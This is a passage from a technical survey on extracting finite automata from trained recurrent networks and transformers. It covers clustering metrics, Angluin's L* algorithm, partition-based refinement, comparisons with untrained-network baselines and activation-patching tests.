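A low compression score can result from rare disagreements, because one disagreement in 30 sampled continuations is enough to fail a pair. If every pair in the random-walk model had the same rate of disagreement, a score of 50% would require the model to disagree on only 2.3% of continuations. The shortest-path model has a more serious problem, because most of its failing pairs must disagree on a large share of their continuations. It scored 14% with 10 sampled continuations and 10% with 30. If its disagreements were rare and evenly spread, a score of 10% with 30 continuations would imply about 46% with 10.

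The probability threshold also affects the scores. In a smaller test of the random-walk model, lowering it from 1% to 0.01% raised compression from 46% to 79%, while distinction recall fell only from 100% to 97%. At 0.0001%, compression reached 99% but recall dropped to 11%, because the model accepted almost everything. Vafa and colleagues conclude that no threshold makes any of the map models coherent. Their conclusion is convincing for the shortest-path models, whose distinction scores stayed below 50% at every threshold. For the random-walk model, however, the amount of measured splitting depends heavily on the threshold.

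They also gave eight language models from 2023 and 2024 a puzzle about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 21% on compression and 56% on distinction recall. Across all eight models, compression ranged from 8% to 53% and distinction recall from 18% to 57%. (The text of the paper gives 40% as the upper limit for compression, but its table lists 53% for the largest Qwen model.)

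A transformer can pass these tests perfectly and still merge q0 and q1 in its last layer, because the tests do not measure clusters. They also would not count a cluster split as a compression failure if minimisation removes it. Comparing the test results with the clusters is useful when clustering separates prefixes of the same state. If the network also treats the continuations of those prefixes differently, the split belongs in the extracted automaton.

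### Overlap between active neurons

Zhang and colleagues, whose transformer writes out each state before computing the next, use the names compression and distinction for measurements inside the network. They record the set N of feed-forward neurons that are active on a prompt p, then calculate how far it overlaps with the set for another prompt p′:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|N_p \cap N_{p'}|}{|N_p \cup N_{p'}|}$$

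For example, two prompts that each activate 40 neurons and share 30 of them have an overlap of 30/50, or 60%. Compression is the overlap between two prompts that lead to the same state, and distinction is one minus the overlap between prompts that lead to different states. Low compression indicates a split, and low distinction indicates a merge.

Both measures were close to 1 on average in late feed-forward layers. Zhang and colleagues show the results as heat maps and give no exact rates. They tested three tasks with 60 states each and got similar results when they repeated one on a larger model. Perfect scores would mean that prompts for the same state activate identical neurons and prompts for different states activate none in common. Almost any clustering of those activation patterns would then recover the states.

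The scores compare prompts at the same step, so they don't rule out a split between steps, and some other results suggest that one may exist. On the main task, Zhang and colleagues assigned most last-layer neurons, each to the state it promotes, then checked which of these were among the most active at each step. On average, 79.7% of the most active neurons belonged to the correct state, but those neurons were only 25.3% of all the neurons assigned to that state. They infer that the network uses different neurons for the same state at different steps. The 25.3% figure could also partly reflect how many neurons they counted as most active. If they are right, clustering prompts from all steps together could produce several clusters per state, which minimisation could combine.

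Because the previous state is written out, the network only has to sort 3,600 combinations of symbol and state into 60 next states. When Zhang and colleagues wrote a false previous state into the prompt, accuracy fell to 1.7%, which confirms that the network relied on the written state. Training on prompts with such errors raised accuracy to 89.6%.

Even with the states written out, the network failed on sequences much longer than those it was trained on. Trained on sequences of up to 20 symbols, it was right on 99% of sequences of length 20, 53% of length 23 and none of length 30. In another test with the same maximum training length, the match between active neurons and the correct state also got much worse after step 20. Compression and distinction scores measured at the training lengths therefore cannot show whether the same groups of neurons would still represent the states on longer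 sequences.

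## Refining the partition with queries and counterexamples

K-means fixes its clusters before the experimenter counts any transitions. If it puts q0 and q1 in one cluster, the basic procedure has no reliable way to detect the mistake. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, call this an inherent weakness of fixed partitions. Researchers usually respond by clustering several times with different settings and keeping the automaton that looks best. Weiss and colleagues instead start with a far too coarse partition and split a region only when the network's outputs prove that it mixes prefixes from different states. They build the automaton with L\*, a much older learning algorithm.

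### Angluin's L\* algorithm

Angluin (1987), in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, showed that an algorithm can learn any regular language exactly if a "teacher" answers two kinds of question: whether a given string is in the language (a membership query) and whether a proposed DFA is correct (an equivalence query). If the DFA is incorrect, the teacher supplies a counterexample, which is a string that the DFA misclassifies.

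L\* records the answers in an observation table. Each row corresponds to a prefix, each column to a suffix, and each entry holds the answer for their concatenation. L\* provisionally treats prefixes with identical rows as one state. This is Myhill-Nerode equivalence checked on a short list of suffixes instead of all suffixes, so the table can merge distinct states but cannot split one.

The upper part of the table contains the prefixes that stand for states, and the lower part contains their one-symbol extensions. The table is closed if every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part, which gives every transition a destination. It is consistent if, whenever two upper prefixes have the same row, appending the same symbol to both gives two prefixes that also have the same row.

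*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) gives an example of a table that isn't closed, for the language of strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's. The empty prefix is in the language and the prefix a is not, so the row for a matches no row in the upper part. L\* moves the row for a to the upper part as a new state and adds rows for its extensions to the lower part.

In the running example, the binary strings without "000", the algorithm proceeds as follows.

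1. The upper part contains only ε, and the only suffix is the empty one. The strings ε, 0 and 1 are all in the language, so L\* proposes a one-state DFA that accepts everything.
2. The teacher returns the counterexample 000. L\* adds 0, 00 and 000 to the upper part and their extensions to the lower part.
3. The prefixes ε, 0 and 00 have the same row, but a further 0 makes only 00 leave the language. The table is inconsistent, so L\* adds the suffix 0, which gives 00 its own row.
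4. The prefixes ε and 0 still share a row, but a further 0 turns them into 0 and 00, whose rows now differ. L\* adds the suffix 00, which separates them.

| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by 0 | Followed by 00 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | accept | accept | accept | q0 |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject | q1 |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject | q2 |
| 000 | reject | reject | reject | q3 |
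| 1, 01, 001 (lower part) | accept | accept | accept | q0 |
| 0000, 0001 (lower part) | reject | reject | reject | q3 |

The table is now closed and consistent, and it describes the four-state target automaton. Filling it takes membership queries on 19 different strings, none longer than six symbols. L\* therefore proposes the right automaton for any network that classifies those 19 strings correctly, even if it misclassifies longer ones. Only the equivalence query can reveal those errors.

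Other versions of L\* keep exactly one prefix for each state, as *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) describes, and use the counterexample to find a new suffix. No two upper rows are then identical, so the table is always consistent.

### Answering equivalence queries with a partition

An experimenter can answer a membership query by running the trained network on the string. Equivalence queries are harder, because no one can compare a network with a DFA on infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues instead compare the DFA with a partition of the network's activation space.

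They explore the network and the DFA side by side. Starting from the empty prefix, they append each symbol in turn and note which region the new vector falls into and which state the DFA reaches. As in Omlin and Giles's method, they extend only the first vector to reach each region. If the network and the DFA classify a string differently, they return it to L\* as a counterexample.

A conflict can also arise without any wrong answer, when one region matches two DFA states. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be prefixes whose vectors share a region but which lead the DFA to different states. L\* always proposes a minimal DFA, so some suffix $s$ distinguishes those states. The DFA therefore gives $w_1s$ and $w_2s$ different answers, but the partition implies that they have the same one. At least one of the two must be wrong, and running the network on both strings shows which.

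Suppose L\* has proposed the correct automaton for the running example while the partition still has a single region. The vectors for ε and 0 share that region, but the DFA is in q0 after ε and in q1 after 0. The suffix 00 distinguishes these states, because the DFA accepts 00 and rejects 000. The network does the same, so the region needs splitting. If the network had accepted 000, the DFA would be wrong and 000 would be a counterexample.

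To split a region, Weiss and colleagues train a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with as wide a margin as possible. Its curved boundary separates the new vector from the vectors that reached the region earlier. Each split adds exactly one region. When several regions instead match one DFA state, they need no correction, because the partition doesn't have to be minimal.

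Starting from one region can stop the exploration too early. In the running example, the first DFA accepts every string, and so does a single accepting region, so the exploration would check ε, 0 and 1, find no conflict and stop. Weiss and colleagues therefore supply one accepted and one rejected string at the start. They also make the first split much finer, cutting the space along the d dimensions in which the conflicting vectors differ most. With d = 10, as in their experiments, this can create up to 1,024 regions.

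The method never returns a false counterexample because it first checks each disagreement against the network. Every state of the final DFA therefore reflects a real difference in the network's outputs. However, agreement between the DFA and the partition does not prove that either matches the network.

### Results on recurrent networks

Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer GRU on each of the seven Tomita languages, including the running example, and recovered each target automaton in under two seconds. They also trained 54 GRUs and LSTMs on randomly generated automata with five or ten states. Within a 30-second limit, 36 extractions recovered the target exactly. Another stopped too early and returned a two-state automaton when the target had five states.

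A harder test used strings of letters and balanced brackets, a language that a DFA can recognise only up to a fixed nesting depth. Weiss and colleagues ran L\* for 400 seconds per network, finding counterexamples either with the partition or by random sampling. They measured fidelity on each network's training strings.

| Network | Fidelity, partition | Fidelity, random sampling | Depth, partition | Depth, random sampling |
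|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 99.98% | 87.12% | 8 | 2 |
| LSTM | 99.98% | 94.19% | 8 | 3 |

Random strings rarely contain deeply nested brackets, but the partition quickly produced short counterexamples such as ((())). K-means with up to 100 clusters did not recover the language to any depth. Its best automata resembled the language up to depth 3 but also accepted some unbalanced strings. These results are the clearest evidence that refinement can succeed where a fixed clustering fails, although they cover only two recurrent networks.

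The method can also expose errors that ordinary testing misses. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but extraction soon revealed that the network incorrectly accepted "25.net". The extraction then produced a 134-state DFA whose accuracy on the training set was close to chance, and the next refinement timed out.

Exact learning produces such large automata because L\* treats every answer as part of the language. Suppose a network classifies every string in the running example correctly except the string of 32 ones, which it wrongly rejects. An exact DFA has to count the ones at the start of the string, so it needs 37 states instead of four. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig compare L\* with KV, another query-based algorithm. KV needs n rounds to learn a DFA with n states, which makes it easy to stop early when the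 behaviour isn't regular. L\* takes fewer rounds and depends less on testing.

### What changes for a transformer

Adriaensen and Maene point out that the method needs only vectors that a partition can divide into regions with a single output label each, so the network doesn't have to be recurrent. The vector just before the output layer meets this condition. They also use a generalisation of L\* that learns Moore machines, so the table can contain any output label.

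With a transformer, the exploration has to run the model on the whole extended prefix to produce the next vector. This change is easy to make because the method already stores the prefix that led to each vector.

More seriously, a transformer has no recurrent step, so unlike a recurrent network, it can give identical top-layer vectors to inequivalent prefixes such as 1 and 10. The exploration would correctly detect that their region needs splitting, but no classifier can separate identical vectors, so the exploration would keep restarting and reaching the same conflict until time ran out.

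Adriaensen and Maene stop each extraction after 30 seconds and return the latest automaton L\* has proposed. That automaton could be correct even if the partition never distinguished q0 from q1. Recording the numbers of counterexamples and attempted splits would help to interpret a time-out. A long run of counterexamples suggests that the network's behaviour is complicated, while repeated failures to split the same region suggest that the vectors don't contain the state.

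L\* defines the states from the network's answers, and the vectors only help to find counterexamples, so recovering the target this way is not by itself evidence that the activations form clusters. Adriaensen and Maene's separate test of state directions is more direct evidence about the vectors.

### Recovering the target from transformers

In the later version of their paper, Adriaensen and Maene report that they recovered the correct automaton in every case where the transformer had learnt the language. But extraction can also succeed when the transformer has not learnt the language. For Parity, it recovered the correct automaton in two of three runs, although the networks' average accuracy was only 0.458 on the last ten positions of strings of length 100. Guessing would score about 0.5, since Parity has two states.

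The networks did better on short prefixes. They averaged 17.083 correct positions before their first error, out of 101 including the start symbol. A network that guessed would average about one. L\* needs the answers for only five strings (ε, 0, 1, 10 and 11) to propose the two-state Parity automaton, and these networks presumably got all five right.

The equivalence check can miss the later errors because it also tends to try only short strings. The exploration extends only one vector per region, so the proper prefixes of any string it visits all lie in different regions. With R regions, it never visits a string longer than R symbols, though resolving a conflict may add a suffix. For example, if the vectors for short Parity prefixes fall into six regions and no conflict appears, the extraction ends without trying any string of seven symbols.

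When the extraction returns the target, the machine's fidelity must equal the network's correctness, because the machine always gives the right answer. The recovered Parity automaton therefore describes its network poorly at length 100, if that network was typical of the three. Reporting only "target recovered in two of three runs" would give the opposite impression.

The extraction times support the same conclusion. The table below covers the networks trained only on accepted strings. "Limit" means a run reached 30 seconds. Fidelity is again measured on the last ten positions at length 100 and averaged over three runs.

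| Language | Fidelity | Seconds for each run | Target recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings that start with 1 | 1.000 | 0.18, 0.15, 0.15 | 0 of 3 |
| Strings of ones only | 1.000 | 0.06, 0.05, 0.06 | 0 of 3 |
| Gridworld with two squares | 1.000 | 0.15, 0.27, 0.13 | 3 of 3 |
| Gridworld with three squares | 0.992 | 0.19, 0.16, 0.16 | 3 of 3 |
| (01)\* | 1.000 | 0.10, 0.11, limit | 2 of 3 (probably a mistake) |
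| (0(01)\*1)\* | 0.621 | limit, limit, limit | 0 of 3 |
| Parity | 0.517 | limit, 0.12, 0.11 | 2 of 3 |

Two Parity runs finished in about a tenth of a second, as fast as the runs on languages that the networks had learnt, so a quick finish is little evidence of how a network behaves on long strings. The Parity networks had an average accuracy of 0.471, while the extracted machines had an average fidelity of 0.517. If the two quick runs recovered the target, the whole difference must come from the third machine, which matched its network on about 14 percentage points more of the late positions than the target would have. The third run, though counted as a failure, had begun to capture the network's errors. Adriaensen and Maene likewise note that, in their main experiment, a large machine returned at the time limit described the transformer slightly better than the target did.

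Sampling long strings after the exploration ends can reveal disagreements to return to L\* as counterexamples. However, Weiss and colleagues found that long counterexamples often made the DFA much larger without helping it generalise, so they always return the shortest one available. If a transformer fails only on long strings, every counterexample is long, and it may be more useful to keep the small automaton and state the length up to which it matches the network.

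### Extracting from a recurrent stand-in

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), who regarded transformers as stateless, extracted their automata from a recurrent model that stood in for the transformer. They trained this model on vectors from the summary token of the encoder BERT. Identical vectors in the recurrent model have identical continuations, so the reasoning behind splitting regions applies again.

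The drawback is that there are now two approximations, because the stand-in may differ from the transformer and the automaton may differ from the stand-in. For languages that the transformer had learnt poorly, the automata had about 30 states. A few irregular answers could cause exact learning to produce automata of that size, but the size alone does not show whether the irregularities came from the transformer or the stand-in.

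Parity gave a stranger result. The automaton agreed with the transformer on 99.63% of strings, but the stand-in from which it came agreed with the transformer on only 49.94%. Let d(X, Y) be the fraction of strings on which X and Y give different answers, with A for the automaton, S for the stand-in and T for the transformer. If all three answer the same strings, then

$$|d(S,T) - d(A,T)| \le d(A,S) \le d(S,T) + d(A,T)$$

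The automaton and the stand-in must therefore have disagreed on between 49.7% and 50.4% of the strings. The automaton matched the stand-in it was derived from no better than chance, even though it matched the transformer almost perfectly.

String length may explain this. If the stand-in computed parity correctly on short strings but failed on longer ones, L\* could have recovered the two-state automaton from the short strings alone. That automaton is correct at every length, so it would match a transformer that computes parity well on the test strings, even where the stand-in fails. The two percentages may also come from different sets of strings, in which case comparing them shows much less.

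Adriaensen and Maene object that such an automaton reflects the stand-in's states. The Parity result complicates this objection, because the automaton's behaviour there was much closer to the transformer's. But similar behaviour does not show where the transformer represents a state, or whether it groups equivalent prefixes at all. The objection still holds on that question, because regions in the stand-in's hidden space are not regions in the transformer's.

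An experimenter who only wants an automaton that behaves like the transformer needs neither a stand-in nor a partition. In 2018, Mayr and Yovine proposed answering equivalence queries by random sampling, which requires only the network's outputs. Weiss describes this as simpler than the partition method but slower.

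## Testing whether the clusters reflect what the network learnt

An automaton can reproduce a transformer's answers without describing anything in its activations. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024), Zhang, Wei and Sun concede that the state transitions of the recurrent model they substitute for the transformer are more of a simulation than an accurate description of how transformers handle formal languages. Clusters can also match the target states in a network that has learnt nothing. An experimenter therefore needs to answer four separate questions.

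| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does the automaton match the target language? | Correctness on strings that played no part in the clustering |
| Does the automaton match the network? | Fidelity on held-out strings and on longer ones |
| Did training create the clusters? | The same clustering on an untrained network and on recent symbols alone |
| Does the network use the clusters? | Swapping activations between prefixes |

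### Correctness and fidelity

On the strings that the network classifies correctly, the automaton's fidelity and correctness are equal. Only the network's errors can show whether the automaton describes the network or the target. If the network misclassifies 5% of the test strings, the target automaton has a fidelity of 95%, although it predicts none of the errors. A different automaton could reach the same 95% by predicting every error but disagreeing with the network on other strings. Fidelity is therefore worth reporting separately for the strings that the network misclassifies.

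High fidelity can also come from an unbalanced test set. In the running example, 92% of random strings of length 32 contain "000", so an automaton that rejects everything has a fidelity of 92% to a perfect network, and above 99.9% at length 100. Scoring accepted and rejected strings separately, within each range of lengths, removes this problem. The sample size also limits the conclusion. If the automaton and the network agree on all of 1,000 random strings, the 95% upper limit on their rate of disagreement is 0.3%, and this limit applies only to strings from the same source.

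The method of comparison matters a great deal for the networks in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026). In the paper's tasks, each input symbol is an element of a group, such as a permutation, and the state is the product of all the symbols so far. One task has 12 states, the even permutations of four objects. At positions 17 to 100, a four-layer transformer identified the right class of four states 99.96% of the time but the exact state only 24.98% of the time. It gave the four states in the class almost equal probabilities, and linear probes could not tell them apart in its hidden vectors.

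Clustering this network could produce three clusters with perfectly consistent transitions, like the two parity clusters in the permutation task of Li, Guo and Andreas. The resulting three-state automaton would describe the network well but the target poorly. If the experimenter compared only the most probable labels, however, its fidelity to the network would also look poor, because tiny differences in probability determine which of the four labels ranks first. Comparing the full output distributions avoids this problem.

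### Clusters in untrained networks

Researchers studying recurrent networks were the first to ask whether clusters reflect what a network learnt. Kolen (1993) warned in *Fool's Gold* that extraction methods can return illusory finite-state descriptions. He then found, in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, that randomly generated recurrent networks show a surprising amount of clustering before any training.

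Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain which clusters to expect. When the initial weights are small, reading a symbol shrinks the distance between any two hidden vectors by at least a constant factor C, which is less than one. If two prefixes us and vs end in the same r symbols s, then

$$\lVert h(us) - h(vs) \rVert \le C^{\,r} \sqrt{N}$$

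where N is the number of hidden units and each unit has a value between 0 and 1. With 16 units and C = 0.5, two hidden vectors can start up to 4 apart, but after five shared symbols they are at most 0.125 apart. K-means on such a network will therefore group prefixes by their recent symbols. Tiňo and colleagues recommend comparing every trained network with two baselines: the machine extracted from the same network before training, and a Markov model, which predicts the next symbol from the last few.

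This proof does not cover transformers, because they have no repeated update. But a transformer's residual stream at the final position starts as a representation of the last symbol, and attention with small random weights averages the earlier positions roughly equally. An untrained transformer's vectors should therefore encode the last symbol strongly and the proportion of each symbol more weakly, and k-means can group the vectors by both.

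### Transition errors in Markovian Circuit Tracing

X ran this comparison in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, clustering the activations of two-layer transformers trained on four-state hidden Markov models. The results here are from the revised version, which replaced the original experiments. He used five random seeds in each of three conditions, which have the same transition probabilities between hidden states and differ only in the symbols those states emit. In the clearest condition, three of the four states emit one characteristic symbol at least 72% of the time. In the least clear, no state emits any symbol more than 25% of the time.

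His error measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the true distribution over next states and Q is the estimate, then

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_j P_j \ln \frac{P_j}{Q_j}$$

It is large when Q gives a common move a low probability, and X is its average over the four states. For comparison, an estimate that made every move equally likely would score 0.367.

| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels | K-means on the last four symbols |
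|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 1.032 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.964 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.779 |

The first row gives little evidence that training improved the clusters. The result is better than with shuffled labels, but the difference of 0.006 between the trained and untrained networks is small enough to be chance (p = 0.32). The middle row is X's best evidence of an improvement, because training lowered the error by 0.049 on average and helped with every seed.

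Suppose the experimenter ignored the network and sorted prefixes into four groups by their last symbol: 1 or 2, 3, 4, and 5 or 6. The published probabilities imply that, with unlimited data, the error would be about 0.10 in the clearest condition and 0.19 in the middle one, lower than the trained network's in both. Choosing those groups requires information that k-means is not given, so training may still have helped in the middle condition. But a transition table as good as X's can be produced without any memory beyond the last symbol.

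X's own recent-symbol baseline, in the last column, is too weak to reveal this. It does worse than treating every move as equally likely. The last four symbols contain plenty of information, since a linear regression on them estimated the probabilities of the hidden states at least as well as a regression on the trained activations, but k-means produced bad groups. A recent-symbol baseline should therefore use the best grouping the experimenter can find.

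We can learn little about transformers from the bottom row. Training stopped once a network's loss came within 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible predictor's (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). In this condition, a predictor that ignored the prefix and always gave the overall symbol frequencies would be within about 0.019 nats, so the networks could meet the stopping rule without learning anything about the hidden state. There was also little to learn, since even a perfect observer would name the right state only 38% of the time, compared with about 37% for always naming the most common one.

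X repeated the experiment with a second set of transition probabilities. The trained networks' errors were 0.158, 0.324 and 0.466, compared with 0.441, 0.465 and 0.486 for shuffled labels, so the decline does not depend on one particular set of probabilities. He added this test and the comparison with untrained networks after fixing the main protocol, and labels both as later additions.

### Recent symbols in the running example

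The running example has the same weakness as X's clearest condition. The last two symbols are enough to identify the correct state for 14 of its 15 prefixes of length three or less, and the last three are enough for all 15, so four perfect clusters on this sample would not be evidence of learning.

Longer prefixes help, but only with q3. Suppose there are 100 prefixes from each state, and every q3 prefix continues for at least three random symbols after its first "000". Sorting them by the number of zeros at the end, up to three, correctly classifies every prefix in q0, q1 and q2, but only the one in eight q3 prefixes that end in "000" again. This is still 78% correct overall, compared with 25% for guessing.

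q0, q1 and q2 can form clusters without any learning, because recent symbols separate them. Recognising q3 requires memory of earlier symbols, but training on accept and reject labels directly rewards the network for separating it. Four clean clusters could therefore result from recent symbols and the training labels together, even if the network has not learnt the automaton.

One way to check is to compare prefixes that end in the same symbols but reach different states. For example, 0001011 and 0010011 have the same length, the same number of zeros and the same last three symbols, but the first reaches q3 and the second q0. If a trained network separates many such pairs and an untrained one does not, training created the distinction. No such pairs exist among q0, q1 and q2, so for those states the experimenter can only check whether the merge rate is lower after training than before.

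Parity would be a cleaner test. Changing the first symbol always changes the state, so in random strings the last few symbols give no information about the state. But parity is also the language that transformers do worst on.

### Swapping activations

The network may not use the clusters to produce its answers, even if training created them. Activation patching can test this by replacing the vector for one prefix (the recipient) with the vector for another (the donor) during a run. If the clusters work as states, a donor from the recipient's cluster should barely change the output, while a donor from another cluster should change it to fit the donor's state.

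X did this with up to 48 pairs per seed and measured the KL divergence between the outputs before and after the swap. In a second test, he replaced the vector at position 12 with a cluster centre and measured how far the output was from the true symbol probabilities of the hidden state matched to that cluster.

| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Swap within a cluster | Swap between clusters | No replacement | Right centre | Wrong centre |
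|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.009 | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Moderately | 0.007 | 0.080 | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Barely | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

In the first two conditions, the outputs depend strongly on the cluster. In the third, the right and wrong centres do equally well. Even in the clearest condition, the right centre leaves an error of 0.323, probably because the target distribution is calculated as if the hidden state were known, while the centre averages over prefixes that don't fully determine it.

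These results are weaker causal evidence than they appear. X swapped in the donor's vector after the last layer, where only the conversion into output scores remains, so the recipient gives exactly the donor's output. He could have obtained the same figures by comparing the outputs of two ordinary runs. The figures confirm that prefixes in one cluster lead to similar predictions, but they cannot show that the network carries the state forward, because no later position receives that vector. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) has a similar limitation. It compares the effect of removing a direction learnt by a linear probe with that of removing random directions, but the edited vectors go only through the output step.

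The study has other limits. Its figures come from hidden Markov models, not DFAs, so they could be better or worse on a regular language. The study gave k-means the true number of states and tested only one layer, with centre replacement at one position. It is also a single-author preprint that nobody seems to have repeated.

### Swaps that test a transition

A more demanding test swaps vectors at an earlier layer, with at least one symbol still to be read. In the running example, the recipient could be 110, which is in q1, and the donor 100, which is in q2. Both are accepted prefixes of the same length that end in 0. The test copies the donor's vector at the third position into the recipient's run, and the network then reads another 0. The correct answer for 1100 is to accept, but the network will reject if it takes the state from the pasted vector.

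*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) studies looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, and describes what this kind of swap should produce. The recipient keeps its own next operation r and receives the donor's state e, so the answer should be r(e). Any other change in the answer might only mean that the swap damaged the computation. The paper also cautions that replacing a whole vector can transfer several properties at once. A donor should therefore resemble the recipient in everything except its state, which is another use for pairs such as 0001011 and 0010011.

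If the answer does not change, the result is ambiguous. The later position can still attend to the first two symbols of 110 and work out the state again, even if the pasted vector contains it. Li and colleagues deal with this by replacing a whole stretch of positions. They change only the first symbol of a string, so that everything after it stays the same, and paste vectors from the original run into the changed one. They score the effect as

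$$\text{NLD} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{changed}}}{LD_{\text{original}} - LD_{\text{changed}}}$$

where LD is the log probability of the original answer minus that of the changed answer. A score of 1 means that the patch fully restored the original answer, and 0 means that it had no effect.

Patching every position of the prefix at one layer always restores the answer, because the rest of the computation then has no other information about the prefix. The useful measure is the smallest number of positions that is enough. If patching the final position alone restores the answer to a later symbol, the clusters at that position describe something the network uses. If most of the prefix must be patched, the state is spread over many positions and the clusters capture only part of it.

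Recurrent networks are easier to test than transformers because a single vector carries forward all the information from earlier symbols. Zhang and Li swapped only the few dimensions that encoded a class of states between two runs of a recurrent network, then let both runs read the same further symbols. The later predictions of the run that received the new values followed the other run's class.

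Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, made a similarly selective change in transformers. They trained the networks on the joint output of two interacting random processes and found the observer's belief about each process in its own part of the residual stream. Pasting in a belief from another sequence moved the next-symbol prediction about 98% of the way to the one that fits the new belief. Mixing the old and new beliefs gave predictions in between, so the network was using a continuous quantity, which a set of clusters would describe only roughly. This kind of change did not work well for some other processes.

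Zhang and colleagues, whose network writes out each state, replaced the activation of one attention head or feed-forward layer at a time with its activation from a prompt that leads to a different state. The largest effects came from replacing the first feed-forward layer's activation at the position of the current input symbol, and those of the late feed-forward layers at the last position. The results show where the network computes the next state, but not whether prompts for the same state are interchangeable, because every replacement came from a prompt for a different state.

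None of these experiments swaps vectors between k-means clusters in a transformer trained on a regular language and then feeds the network more symbols. This would be easy to try on the running example, using replacement vectors from the same cluster and from other clusters, with an untrained network for comparison.

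## How the results compare with recurrent networks

Several large studies report that clustering fails on recurrent networks more often than their design suggests. A recurrent network's hidden vector has to contain everything about the past that still matters, so its automaton states should be easier to cluster than a transformer's.

### Clusters in well-trained networks

Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, tested whether hidden vectors form groups that correspond to automaton states. They used 59 regular languages, 54 of them defined by randomly generated machines with up to 12 states. For each language they trained LSTMs, GRUs and two types of Elman network (the simplest recurrent design), one with tanh activations and one with ReLU. They trained each type at three sizes, twice per size, which gave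 1,416 networks, and kept the 1,350 with accuracy of at least 80%. The training strings had 1 to 15 symbols. For each network, they clustered about 10,000 different hidden vectors taken from another 2,000 strings.

Their ambiguity score measures how far a cluster mixes states. With $n_{qc}$ and $n_c$ as in the merge rate, and |Q| for the number of target states, the ambiguity of cluster c is

$$\text{amb}(c) = -\sum_q \frac{n_{qc}}{n_c} \log_{|Q|} \frac{n_{qc}}{n_c}$$

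A cluster's ambiguity is 0 when all its vectors belong to one state, and 1 when they are spread evenly over all states. The weighted ambiguity of a clustering is the average of its clusters' ambiguities, weighted by cluster size. Merging q0 with q1 on the 15 short prefixes of the running example gives a weighted ambiguity of 0.37.

If all states are equally common, weighted ambiguity equals one minus homogeneity. It therefore detects clusters that merge states, but not states that are split across clusters. Muškardin and colleagues call a clustering perfect when the score is zero, but the score would also be zero if every vector had its own cluster.

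| Method | Given the true states? | Perfect results on 1,350 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 1,235 (91%) |
| Linear discriminant analysis | yes | 1,003 (74%) |
| K-means with eight clusters per state | no | 783 (58%) |
| Mean shift with a narrow search radius | no | 1,331 (99%) |

Mean shift finds the densest regions and determines the number of clusters itself. Its 99% result means little because it produced up to 1,500 clusters from roughly 2,500 vectors, which Muškardin and colleagues acknowledge weakens their case. The k-means result is more informative, with an average ambiguity of only 0.018 but a worst case of 0.67.

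K-means needed at least four clusters per state to achieve low ambiguity. A possible explanation comes from a hand-built network whose hidden vector depends on the last transition, so it has a cluster for every combination of state and symbol. For the running example, that would mean eight clusters: three for q0, one each for q1 and q2, and three for q3. Minimisation removes such splits, and the automata extracted from perfect clusterings did reduce to the target. The researchers also added noise to hand-built networks and retrained them. On the 95 that reached 100% accuracy, k-means with eight clusters per state was perfect 90 times, so the starting weights matter.

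Ambiguity fell during training as accuracy rose. The rank correlation between the two was −0.87 for an Elman network, −0.96 for an LSTM and −0.90 for a GRU. Ambiguity stayed constant on strings of 100 to 200 symbols if the network remained accurate at those lengths.

The same group (Muskardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2024) later added context-free languages, such as balanced brackets of any depth, in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*. They report that clustering was substantially less accurate on these languages and conclude that it is not a reliable way to simplify networks for tasks such as natural language processing. Some decline is unavoidable because no finite set of clusters can represent every nesting depth.

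### States that recurrent networks merge

In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) found a more systematic merging of states. They trained recurrent networks on about 500 randomly generated regular languages, whose smallest DFAs had up to 14 states. They then trained classifiers to recover the DFA state from the hidden vector. Linear classifiers did as well as nonlinear ones, but neither recovered individual states very accurately, and accuracy fell as the automata grew.

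Merging some of the states improved accuracy. The merging algorithm tries every pair of states, merges the pair that gives the highest accuracy, and repeats. Any merge makes the task easier by leaving fewer classes, but random merges helped less than the algorithm's. A few well-chosen merges were usually enough to reach 90% accuracy.

To check that the merged groups also behave like states, they measured transitional accuracy. Let f be the classifier and α the map from states to groups. Transitional accuracy is the share of moves for which

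$$\alpha(f(h_{t+1})) = \alpha(\delta(f(h_t), x_{t+1}))$$

Classifying the next hidden vector should give the same group as classifying the current one and then applying the DFA's transition. The measure of this agreement was also high after a few merges.

The merged states tend to have similar roles. In a language of simple email addresses, the algorithm first merged two states that each read a run of the letters a to d, but in different parts of the address. In a language of fixed-length dates, it merged states that occur at the same position in the string.

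A correct recurrent network has to give inequivalent prefixes different hidden vectors, so the email merge can't be exact in such a network. Either the vectors differ in a way that the classifiers missed, or the network makes mistakes. The second explanation seems plausible because even a nonlinear classifier with more parameters than it needed never fitted its training data perfectly.

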